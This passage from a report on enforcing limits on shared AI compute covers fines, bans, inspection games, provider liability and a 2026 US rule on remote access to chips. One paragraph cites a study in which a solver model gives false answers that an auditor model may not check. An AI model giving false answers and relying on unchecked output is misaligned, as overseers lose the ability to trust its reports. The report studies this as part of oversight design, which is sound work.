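| Publicity | Unknown | Unknown | Hard to control or reverse |

A deposit solves the problem of collecting the money, because the provider already holds it. But a company that borrows $2 million at 10% interest to pay the deposit will pay $200,000 a year in interest, a tenth of the subsidy. A startup with $1 million could not pay the deposit. The funder could instead charge everyone the full $3 an hour and refund $2 at the end of the year unless it had found misuse. This puts the same $2 million at stake but lets the company build up the deposit as it uses the chips. Either way, someone other than the body that keeps the money should decide whether the company forfeits it.

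A ban takes away future benefits instead of cash, so it can deter a company that could not pay a large fine. A one-year ban costs the company $2 million in lost subsidy only if it expects to use its whole allocation next year. If it plans to use half, the ban costs it $1 million, and if its project is ending or it is about to buy its own chips, the ban costs it nothing. Even if it would use the whole allocation, a company that values money a year from now at 90% of money today would count the loss as $1.8 million, which is not quite enough to deter it. A two-year ban would cost it about $3.4 million.

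The monitor can combine a ban with a fine, but their deterrent effects do not always add together. A fine that bankrupts the company makes the ban irrelevant, so a smaller fine that the company can survive may deter it more, because the ban would then also take away its future access.

Bans can also waste useful work. Becker points out that a fine costs society little beyond the expense of collection, while most other punishments hurt people besides the offender. A ban might end a medical research project because a manager in another department diverted its compute hours. The damage is smaller if other projects can use the chips, but the monitor should still prefer a fine when the company can pay.

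Publicity works as a penalty if customers, investors or funders care about the breach. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) say in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that penalties should account for costs the market already imposes. If a published finding would cost the company $500,000 in lost business, a $2 million fine could be reduced to $1.5 million. But a client who got cheap work out of the misuse may not mind it, and a correction may not repair the reputation of a wrongly accused company.

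### When managers gain and shareholders pay

The analysis so far treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the manager who diverts the hours may collect a bonus while the shareholders pay the fine. Suppose the manager in the running case expects a $50,000 bonus for the commercial work, and the company's harshest sanction is dismissal, which would cost the manager $100,000. With p at 0.2, the manager's average loss is $20,000, less than the $50,000 gain. A larger fine on the company would not change that calculation unless the company found a better way to control its managers.

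Arlen and Kraakman argue that companies can do a good deal by themselves. They can require a second person to approve large jobs, or tie pay to long-term profits, which any fines would reduce. But a manager who expects to leave soon may not care about long-term profits, and one who will lose their job without a new contract has little to fear from dismissal. Arlen and Kraakman cite research finding that publicly traded firms are more likely to commit crimes when their managers own a smaller share of the company. This conflict of interest between managers and the company matters less in a startup whose founders own and run it, because a fine on the company also falls on the people who made the decision.

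Penalties on individuals add deterrence when the company's own sanctions are too weak. The manager in this example would need to face a total loss of $250,000 to be deterred. Dismissal accounts for $100,000 of that, and a public authority might impose the remaining $150,000 as a fine. A funder usually cannot fine a company's employees, but it can refuse future applications that name the same project leader.

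*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives a similar example involving accidents. An employee can reduce the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. If the firm's heaviest sanction is to withhold a wage of about $32,000, taking care saves the employee only about $970 on average, so the employee doesn't take care. Adding a $100,000 public fine raises the saving to about $4,000, and the employee takes care. The firm has to pay higher wages to make up for the risk of the fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

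In their model, the firm's own liability should then fall by $100,000, since it already pays for the employee's fine through higher wages. Arlen and Kraakman disagree when the wrongdoing is deliberate. They argue that a firm that does not profit from the offence will not raise wages to cover a penalty its employees can avoid by obeying the law. On this view, the company in the running case should still face the full $2 million even if the manager also pays a penalty.

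A large fine on the company can also discourage it from looking for misuse. Suppose managers misuse compute in 30% of years, for their own benefit and not the company's, and the monitor finds the misuse 20% of the time. With a $2 million fine, the company expects to pay 0.3 × 0.2 × $2 million = $120,000 a year. An internal audit programme would halve the misuse rate to 15%, but its records would raise the monitor's chance of finding the remaining cases to 60%. The company's expected fines would rise to $180,000 a year, so it would save money by not running the programme.

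Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty that the authority reduces for firms that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report what they find. The reduced penalty should still equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. In this example, that is $400,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $667,000. With the programme, the company would expect to pay $60,000 a year in fines. Even if the programme cost $20,000 to run, the company would be $40,000 better off than without it.

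The reduction in the penalty should depend on internal checks that an outsider can verify, such as regular reviews of job logs. Arlen and Kraakman warn that courts are poor judges of matters like pay policy, because a bonus scheme that rewards good work may also reward profitable misconduct. They would leave such choices to the company and rely on the remaining penalty to make it choose well.

### Maximum penalties under current law

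US export controls and the EU AI Act give a sense of the penalties that public authorities can impose on AI companies. The figures for export controls come from a law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026), and those for the AI Act come from Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

| Law | Conduct covered | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, civil | Exporting or re-exporting controlled chips without a required licence, supplying barred users, or knowingly taking part in a violation | About $370,000 per violation or twice its value, whichever is greater |
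| US export controls, criminal | Violations that prosecutors take to court, generally only the most serious, such as deliberate evasion | $1 million, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Failing to document a model or summarise its training data; for the most advanced models only, also failing to evaluate risks or report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

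Neither regime covers the breach in the running case, where an approved domestic company switches hours from one lawful project to another. The company has broken the terms of its access, so the consequences depend mainly on its contract and the subsidy's rules. Export controls become relevant if the chips or their users are restricted. Most of these controls apply regardless of intent, and according to the briefing, data centre operators may be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users that come in through their tenants. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide the models, wherever they get their computing power.

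The sizes of the penalties can still be compared with Becker's formula. If the US civil maximum applied to the diverted hours, and they were valued at their market price of $600,000, the penalty would be at most $1.2 million. At p = 0.2, its expected cost would be $240,000, too little to offset a $400,000 gain. But the maximum applies to each violation. If the authority treated the same hours as six violations worth $100,000 each, the total could reach about $2.2 million, and the expected cost of about $440,000 would exceed the gain. The authority can also deny a company export privileges, which is a heavier penalty for a business that depends on trading in American chips.

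The maximum EU fine is €15 million for companies with annual turnover of up to €500 million. If the chance of detection is 20% (p = 0.2), that fine could outweigh a gain of up to €3 million. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, which could outweigh a gain of up to €60 million. A developer that expected to gain more than that by skipping a risk evaluation and releasing a model early would have to face a higher chance of detection or a different penalty to be deterred.

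Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an EU order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a one-off fine. If the €10 billion developer earned €3 billion a year from the model in question, a suspension of more than about five weeks would cost it more than the maximum fine.

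## How the monitor and the organisation respond to each other

Becker's condition treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a monitor can change its audit rate when organisations change their behaviour. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature, because Crusoe behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. An inspection game avoids this mistake by modelling the monitor and the organisation as players who each anticipate what the other will do.

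### Building the game

In the running case, the company decides each year whether to misuse compute, and the monitor decides whether to audit the company. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. Misuse gains the company G = $400,000. An audit finds the misuse with probability d = 0.8, and the company then loses F = $2 million. Each audit costs the monitor c = $20,000. Catching a breach is worth B = $400,000 to the monitor, because the funder recovers the misspent subsidy. The other $1.6 million of the penalty goes to the treasury and doesn't benefit the monitor.

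The table shows each player's average result, counting the funder's losses as the monitor's own.

| | The monitor audits | The monitor does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **The company misuses compute** | Company: −$1,200,000; monitor: −$100,000 | Company: +$400,000; monitor: −$400,000 |
| **The company complies** | Company: $0; monitor: −$20,000 | Company: $0; monitor: $0 |

In the top left cell, the company keeps its $400,000 gain but pays an average penalty of $1.6 million (0.8 × $2 million). The funder loses $400,000, recovers $320,000 on average and spends $20,000 on the audit.

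In each cell, one of the players would do better by switching. If the monitor is certain to audit, the company complies. But if the company is certain to comply, the monitor saves $20,000 by not auditing, and without audits the company does better by misusing compute. Once misuse is certain, auditing is worthwhile again. The game's only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, where each player chooses between its options with fixed probabilities and neither can do better by changing its own.

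To find those probabilities, let q be the audit rate and v the violation rate, the probability that the company misuses compute. Misuse brings the company G − qdF on average. It would always misuse compute if this were positive and never if it were negative, so it is willing to do either only when the result is zero:

q* = G ÷ (dF) = $400,000 ÷ (0.8 × $2,000,000) = 25%.

An audit brings the monitor vdB − c on average. By the same reasoning, the monitor is willing both to audit and not to audit only when

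v* = c ÷ (dB) = $20,000 ÷ (0.8 × $400,000) = 6.25%.

With 100 companies like this one, about six misuse compute in a typical year. The monitor spends $500,000 on 25 audits, catches 1.25 cases on average and recovers $500,000, which covers the cost of the audits. But about five cases a year go undetected, and the funder is $2.5 million worse off than if every company had complied without any audits.

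*Comment on Tullock, Hechter, and Wildavsky* (Rasmusen, 1992) explains that a player's actions only have to seem random to the other player, so companies do not have to choose at random. Small differences that the monitor cannot see, such as an urgent contract or a cautious finance director, may decide whether each company misuses compute. The monitor knows only that about one company in 16 will.

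The formulas apply only if the penalty and the value of catching a breach are both large enough. If the penalty F were below $500,000, the company would misuse compute even if it were certain of an audit. Raising F past that point would cut the violation rate from 100% to 6.25%. If the value of catching a breach, B, were below $25,000, the monitor would never audit. This is a problem with small allocations. A research group with 5,000 GPU-hours receives a subsidy of only $10,000, so a monitor that judged each $20,000 audit separately would never audit the group, and no fine would deter it.

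### Why a larger fine may not reduce misuse

Suppose the authority doubles the penalty to $4 million. At first the monitor still audits a quarter of companies, so misuse costs a company $800,000 on average and every company complies. The monitor then spends $20,000 an audit and finds nothing, so it audits less. Once the audit rate falls below 12.5%, misuse becomes profitable again. At the new equilibrium, the audit rate is 12.5%, half what it was before the penalty doubled, and the violation rate is back to 6.25%.

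Doubling the fine doesn't even save the funder money, because the monitor spends half as much on audits but also catches half as many offenders and recovers half as much subsidy.

Tsebelis proved the general result in 1989 and used it as the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). In *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries* (1991), he applied it to firms and concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, a higher fine reduces how often the agency enforces the law and leaves the firm's behaviour unchanged. Each player's probability has to keep the other indifferent, so the violation rate depends on the monitor's costs and benefits, and the audit rate depends on the company's. The next table changes one feature of the running case at a time.

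| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6.25% |
| Penalty doubles to $4 million | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Companies receive $200,000 a year for complying | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Cost of an audit halves to $10,000 | 25% | 3.1% |
| Value of catching a breach doubles to $800,000 | 25% | 3.1% |
| Audits always find misuse | 20% | 5% |

Rewarding honest companies fails for the same reason as raising the fine, because the monitor responds to better behaviour by auditing less. An authority that wants less misuse should change the payoffs of the monitoring agency, as Tsebelis puts it. Cheaper audits reduce misuse because the monitor still finds them worthwhile when misuse is rarer.

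Tsebelis's evidence for this result was indirect. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences that found the research on deterrence too weak to confirm that penalties reduce crime or to estimate by how much. The research could be this inconclusive because penalties have no effect or because researchers measured a real effect badly.

### When fines do reduce misuse

Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated the result in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* William Bianco thought that the model should allow the players to meet repeatedly. A monitor that deals with the same companies every year has a reason to conduct audits that are not worthwhile in themselves. If it audits slightly more than 25% of companies, it spends about $5,000 per company and they all comply. Stopping would save that $5,000 once, but when the companies noticed, they would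 go back to misusing compute 6.25% of the time, and the funder's annual loss per company would rise from $5,000 to $25,000. If the monitor values money a year from now at 90% of money today, the extra losses in later years are equivalent to losing $180,000 today, so it keeps auditing.

In that repeated game, doubling the fine lets the monitor maintain full compliance with half as many audits. But repetition does not guarantee full compliance. Rasmusen notes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has a huge variety of possible equilibria, and repeated inspection has the same problem. The companies and the monitor could instead settle into the old pattern of occasional audits and occasional misuse.

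Peter Ordeshook objected that a model of crime needs more than two players, but adding companies with different gains does not by itself overturn the result. Suppose 100 companies have gains spread evenly between zero and $800,000, the monitor cannot tell them apart, and catching any of them is worth $400,000 to it. The monitor raises its audit rate to about 47%, at which point only the six or so companies with the most to gain still misuse compute. If the penalty doubles, the audit rate halves and the same companies misuse compute.

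Adding someone who controls the monitor's budget changes the result more. If a ministry funds exactly 25 audits a year and requires the monitor to do them all, misuse is profitable for the half of companies that would gain more than $400,000. A $4 million penalty raises that cut-off to $800,000 and deters everyone. The paradox depends on the monitor being free to audit less when misuse falls.

Tsebelis extended his model in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), giving the players incomplete information in one version and more than two options in another. Changing the penalty still changed the behaviour of the police and not the amount of crime. On shared compute, a higher fine might also just shift misuse to the least-watched route.

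Real companies may not calculate as carefully as the game assumes. Tsebelis argues that the same equilibrium results if each side switches to whatever has recently worked better, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It studies a similar game between two AI models, a solver that answers problems and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. As with the company and the monitor, a stronger penalty for the solver reduces auditing at the equilibrium. But players who learn gradually do not in general converge on that equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues therefore kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, which cut false answers to programming problems by up to 52%.

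A monitor and a group of companies that learn from experience might likewise go through waves of misuse and enforcement. A fine could then reduce misuse for several years before the monitor cut its audits. Companies might also react to a well-publicised fine without checking the audit rate. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds the inspection game using mostly British studies of crime, concludes that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law. It therefore contradicts Tsebelis on both rewards and fines.

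The equilibrium can also break down when most companies are honest. Suppose only five companies in 100 would ever consider misusing compute. Even if all five did, a random audit would recover only 0.05 × 0.8 × $400,000 = $16,000 on average, less than the audit costs. A monitor that judged audits by what they recovered would conduct none, and those five companies could misuse compute every year whatever the size of the fine. To deter them, the monitor would need cheaper audits, a way to identify the five, or an obligation to audit even at a loss.

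The last objections concern fines that change the monitor's own payoff. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, argue that Tsebelis's result is misleading because the two players' payoffs are not independent, and they consider tax evasion a clear example. A tax authority may collect the fines it imposes, so a larger fine gives it more reason to investigate. If the monitor in the running case kept the whole $2 million penalty, B would rise to $2 million and the violation rate would fall to 1.25%. Doubling the penalty would halve that rate again. However, a monitor that stands to gain this much may be too quick to conclude that a violation occurred.

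The fine can also affect the monitor's costs. The monitor's own staff may be able to conduct a few audits cheaply, but more would require expensive outside specialists. Suppose the cost of one more audit rises in proportion to the audit rate and reaches $20,000 at a rate of 25%. Doubling the fine lowers the audit rate to 12.5%, where one more audit costs $10,000, so the violation rate falls to about 3.1%. But companies facing a $4 million fine may hire more lawyers. If that raised the cost of each audit from $20,000 to $30,000, the violation rate would rise to 9.4%.

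Given these objections, the paradox is a concern in one common situation, where a monitor decides each year whether more audits are worthwhile and gets no benefit from the fines. A funder that raises penalties then should expect pressure to cut the audit budget soon afterwards.

### Committing to an audit rate

The monitor can avoid the equilibrium by announcing an audit rate in advance and committing to it. If it commits to auditing 26% of companies, misuse costs a company 0.26 × $1.6 million = $416,000 on average, which is more than the company gains. With 100 companies, the monitor spends $520,000 on audits and no company misuses compute, whereas the equilibrium without commitment leaves the funder $2.5 million worse off.

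Tsebelis argues that letting the monitor move first makes no difference to the outcome. If the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, the public stops offending, and the police then want to patrol less. This argument assumes that the monitor can revise its choice. A monitor that has committed to a rate cannot cut back, so the outcome depends on whether companies believe the commitment is binding.

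A rate of 26% leaves little room for error. If audits find misuse only 70% of the time, the monitor needs to audit at least 28.6% of companies, and if it also turns out that the gain from misuse is $450,000, it needs to audit 32.1%. Auditing 35% would be enough even in the second case and would cost $700,000 a year, still far less than $2.5 million.

A larger fine becomes useful again once the monitor commits to an audit rate. With a $4 million penalty, the monitor could commit to a rate of 13% instead of 26% and still deter every company. But *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a forum post that models developers' incentives to join a regulatory scheme, points out that a larger fine may discourage developers from joining as well as from cheating. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging developers from joining.

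### Making the promise credible

A monitor that commits to an audit rate pays every year for audits that find almost nothing, because they deter unauthorised use. Someone in charge of the budget will eventually propose cutting them. Companies that expect this will not believe the announced rate, so the monitor has to make the rate hard to lower later.

A protected budget removes most of the monitor's temptation to cancel audits. The funder could set aside money that the monitor can spend only on audits, and must return any it does not spend, or it could pay an outside auditor in advance for 26 audits a year. Either way, the monitor saves nothing by cancelling an audit. The protection needs to last several years, because a company considering a long project will also care about the audit rate in the project's later stages.

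Publishing the number of audits lets companies check whether the monitor kept its promise. If the monitor announces 26 audits but reports nine, companies can adjust their expectations, which gives the monitor a reason to do all 26. However, the number of audits doesn't show how thorough they were. If overworked auditors glance at one job each and find misuse only 20% of the time, 26 audits per 100 companies produce an expected penalty of just $104,000. The monitor should therefore also publish how many jobs its auditors examined and what kinds of records they obtained.

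Companies also need to know that the monitor is not sparing its friends or avoiding difficult targets. The monitor could publish a numbered list of companies and a rule for selecting from it using the results of a future public lottery. After the lottery, anyone could apply the rule and see which companies the monitor should have audited. The monitor can announce the selection if the provider has already locked the records for the year under audit.

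A public draw limits the monitor's freedom to audit a company it has good reason to suspect. The monitor could use the draw only to select the 26% of companies it has promised to audit, and fund investigations of specific suspicions from a separate budget. Otherwise, a year with many investigations would use up the money for the random audits it promised.

### Thresholds as a promise not to look

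A published threshold is also a commitment, and it can work against the monitor, because it tells customers that nobody will examine smaller jobs.

Moon and colleagues examined this weakness in a game-theoretic model of cloud monitoring for RAND, an American research organisation, in June 2025. According to Ansari, they consider splitting the training of BLOOM, an openly available language model, into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. A monitor that examined only jobs of at least 10^23 operations would miss all of them. The whole BLOOM run comes to about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which is small by current standards. To hide a run of 10^26 operations, a developer would need 10,000 jobs of 10^22 operations each, and coordinating so many would be harder and more likely to attract attention.

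Moon and colleagues recommend combining measurements of computing with methods that do not depend on a threshold. One is to check who customers are and what they intend to do, which applies equally to a customer with one large job and a customer with 58 small ones. They also identify aeful signal in the proportion of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. AI work consists largely of such operations, so a high proportion suggests AI even when the job is small. Like other signals of the type of work, it would not help in the running case.

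Counting operations leaves gaps even when nobody splits a job. Ansari summarises four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- A developer can improve an existing model with a further round of training that stays below the threshold.
- It can transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, for example by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs.
- It can train a small model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards.
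- It can use less computing for training and more when the model is answering questions.

In each case, the finished system can do more than the operation count for its latest training run suggests. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, and developers report this figure themselves. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

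A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Ansari notes that the computing used for the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, today's frontier models would use a sixteenth as much computing as those trained two years later. A threshold that once covered a few developers would gradually cover many more, and a monitor with a fixed budget would have to audit each one less often.

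Regulators can count hardware capacity instead of the operations in a run. The 2023 US executive order required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and a set networking speed. But developers are learning to train models on scattered hardware, and Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registering clusters by their processing speed or memory, rather than relying only on limits for models. With such a register, the monitor knows where capacity exists before anyone uses it, but not what a registered cluster is doing, so it still has to decide whom to audit.

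The inspection game gives a rough estimate of how often a monitor needs to audit companies that run only small jobs. If the monitor audits only companies that run jobs of more than 20,000 GPU-hours, the company in the running case can avoid an audit by splitting its 200,000 diverted hours into smaller jobs. If splitting wastes a tenth of the computing, the company's gain falls from $400,000 to $340,000. To deter it, the monitor would have to audit companies with only small jobs at a rate of at least $340,000 ÷ $1.6 million, or about 21%. That is nearly as high as the 25% it needs for everyone else, because splitting reduces the company's gain so little.

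## Getting providers, staff and offenders to report misuse

Audits are expensive partly because auditors start out knowing little. A compute provider already knows who is using its chips and for roughly what kind of work. An engineer at the company knows which client a job is for, and the manager who approved it knows whether anyone had permission. None of them has much reason to share this with the monitor, so the monitor has to offer them an incentive.

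### Why a provider may stay silent

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers collect data on customers and their work for billing, marketing and maintenance. But a provider can lose money by acting on what it sees, because the offender is a paying customer. In the running case, the provider receives $3 for each GPU-hour, $1 from the company and $2 from the funder, whatever the chips are used for. If a tenth of that is profit, the provider makes $300,000 a year from the company's use. Reporting the company puts that profit at risk, unless other customers are waiting for the chips.

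Checks also cost money, and honest customers may dislike them. A hospital that trains models on patient records, or a startup with a secret method, may prefer the provider that inspects customers least. A provider that inspected its customers while its rivals did not could therefore lose honest customers too, which is a reason to impose the same duties on every provider.

The conflict of interest is stronger when the provider and the customer belong to the same company. Some leading AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with companies that run them. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover internal use, so that a developer cannot avoid oversight by not counting itself as a customer. A monitor would still have reason to distrust one department's report on another.

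### Record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as intermediaries between regulators and the developers of the most advanced AI. Besides keeping models and data secure, providers would have three roles:

- As record keepers, they would store basic information about who used how much computing, which investigators could consult after an incident.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some properties of their work, such as whether a training run had passed a reporting threshold.
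- As enforcers, they would limit or refuse computing to customers who broke the rules.

Other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks keep records and act to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues think that providers could classify and measure some kinds of work using mostly information they already have, but could not yet check details such as training data without seeing customers' files. The proposal is therefore better suited to limits on who uses compute and how much they use than to limits on what they use it for.

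The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when it makes sense to hold an intermediary liable for someone else's misconduct. He gave four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the offenders do not deter enough of it.
- Intermediaries have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Intermediaries can and will prevent it reliably, whatever offenders want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
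- Legal rules can induce intermediaries to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Shared compute often meets Kraakman's condition about penalties, since a startup with $1 million cannot pay a $2 million fine. Providers also have weak private incentives to prevent misuse. Whether offenders have alternatives depends on which limit they break. A company that loses its place in a subsidised pool cannot get the subsidy elsewhere, but a developer avoiding a safety rule may be able to rent from a provider abroad. Some misuse is also harder to detect. A provider can easily check a customer's identity, but would need to read contracts and code to find out that the company in the running case had diverted its hours. Kraakman's conditions therefore support liability for failing to check identity or scale much more strongly than liability for failing to notice a change of purpose.

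### Three liability rules

Under strict liability, the provider pays whenever a customer misuses its chips, even if the provider was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it skipped checks the law required. A third option is to hold providers liable in general but protect those that report misuse they find.

Suppose the provider in the running case has discovered the diverted hours. If it reports them, the funder bans the company and the provider loses $300,000 in profit. If it stays silent, audits have a 20% chance of exposing the misuse, and the funder bans the company if they do. The table shows the provider's average loss, assuming any penalty on the provider itself is $2 million.

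| Rule | The provider reports | The provider stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Strict liability | $2,300,000 | $460,000 |
| Liability for careless checks, after careful ones | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Liability with protection for reporting | $300,000 | $460,000 |

Reporting misuse is worthwhile for a provider only if it is protected when it reports. Strict liability gives the provider a reason to prevent misuse, but once misuse has happened, reporting it turns a possible penalty into a certain one. The provider might prefer to end the contract quietly, leaving the customer free to repeat the misuse elsewhere. If providers are liable only for careless checks, a provider that follows the required procedure is protected, but it has no reason to pass on the results unless the procedure requires it to report them.

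Protecting providers that report misuse does not ensure that they look for it. Suppose a check costs $10,000 a year per customer and finds misuse half the time it occurs, and that 6.25% of customers misuse compute. Each case the provider finds and reports saves it $160,000, the difference between the two figures in the table's last row. The check is worth 0.0625 × 0.5 × $160,000 = $5,000 a year per customer, half its cost, so the provider would not carry it out.

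The monitor could add a modest fine for skipping the check. If it inspected half of the provider's customer files each year, a fine of a little over $10,000 for each missing check would close the gap. The monitor can confirm that a check took place much more easily than it can confirm misuse. A provider might pay an outside firm to do the checks, but that firm would also have a reason to please its client.

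Large penalties for not reporting can produce too many reports. If a provider risks $2 million by staying silent and nothing by reporting, it may pass on every odd reading, and the monitor will have to find the few real cases among them. The law can reduce these excess reports by specifying what the provider must report and asking it to include supporting records. Customers also need to know what the provider will hand over, since a vague duty to report "suspicious" work could drive away those with confidential data.

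### The US rule on remote access

The United States recently made data centres responsible for knowing who uses their chips. Its export controls had long focused on hardware shipments. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips apparently could still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

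The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had already begun to require checks on customers. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed certain chips to go to China only if the recipient screened its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. In June, CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners, wherever those customers operated.

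On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access. Its *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in third countries. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency considers comments. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

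The rule restricts access by companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a group of countries that US regulations call D:5. The group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power needs a licence, wherever the data centre is.

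The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of chips' combined computing power. This equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. In three months, these chips could perform at most about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the TPP threshold notably low. An earlier Biden administration rule that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

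BIS adds up the access that all restricted companies receive at one data centre, and across "linked" data centres that share resources and workloads. Seven customers with 114 H100 chips each (the number in the running case) at one data centre would together exceed the limit. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres might stay below the limit at every one, and somebody would have to link the providers' records to detect this.

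### What providers must do

A data centre that already gave restricted companies this much access before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre's owner or operator also needs permission if chips installed earlier for a permitted purpose are later used to provide restricted access. WilmerHale adds that this applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

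BIS expects data centres abroad to check whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers. Suppliers must ask about the results, keep records and warn recipients that a later change of use may require a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The rule makes it risky for a supplier to remain ignorant, because "knowledge" under export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that a supplier knows of a violation if a foreign data centre will not or cannot provide enough information to verify compliance. National Law Review describes the same refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a data centre that does not check its customers may find it hard to buy more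 chips, which gives it a commercial reason to check.

Ownership checks cannot show whom a customer is working for. A Singaporean company with Singaporean owners could rent chips and train a model for a client in China. The rule covers this kind of indirect access, including, as Jones Day notes, remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies. A provider would therefore have to ask about its customers' customers and rely largely on what it was told.

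The one exception is that a data centre may provide computing without a licence for systems used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, such as an online shop's recommendations, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Because the exception depends on the purpose of the work, it has the usual difficulty that the provider has to know what that purpose is.

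Separate provisions require a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments each month.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, Nvidia has begun requiring partners to sell at least 51% of their services to clients outside China and to join its system for tracking chips. The 51% figure fits an older US restriction that, according to BIS, applies when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Meeting Nvidia's condition does not guarantee compliance with the new rule. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could meet the condition while renting 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold.

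### Whether governments should control cloud access

BIS may lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. It used to advise that export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power to restrict remote access to technologies such as AI chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the Senate has not voted on it in the ten months since. If the Senate does not vote before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

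Without the Act, a company penalised under the rule could argue that BIS had no power to regulate a service. BIS maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it banned shipments to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. Penalising a provider for conduct that BIS's own advice seemed to permit would do little to deter misuse, because the provider could not have taken the penalty into account.

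The main argument for controlling cloud access is that a rented chip can train the same model as a purchased one. If the US restricts only purchases, a company can avoid the restriction by moving its data abroad and renting chips there. Tom's Hardware mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asia to do this. Opponents can reply that renting leaves the chips with a provider that can monitor their use and cut it off. If controls on cloud access push customers towards smuggled or Chinese-made chips, the US government loses that control.

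Heim and colleagues warn that customers may also move to countries with weaker oversight, and that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad. They therefore consider adoption by many countries essential. The November rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to American chips wherever they are used. A data centre in Malaysia that uses these chips and ignores the rule risks losing future shipments. That threat will weaken if chips from outside US control become good enough to replace Nvidia's.

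### Paying offenders to come forward

The offender usually knows the most about misuse. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an authority can get offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence by offering them a guaranteed penalty slightly below what they would expect to pay on average if they stayed silent.

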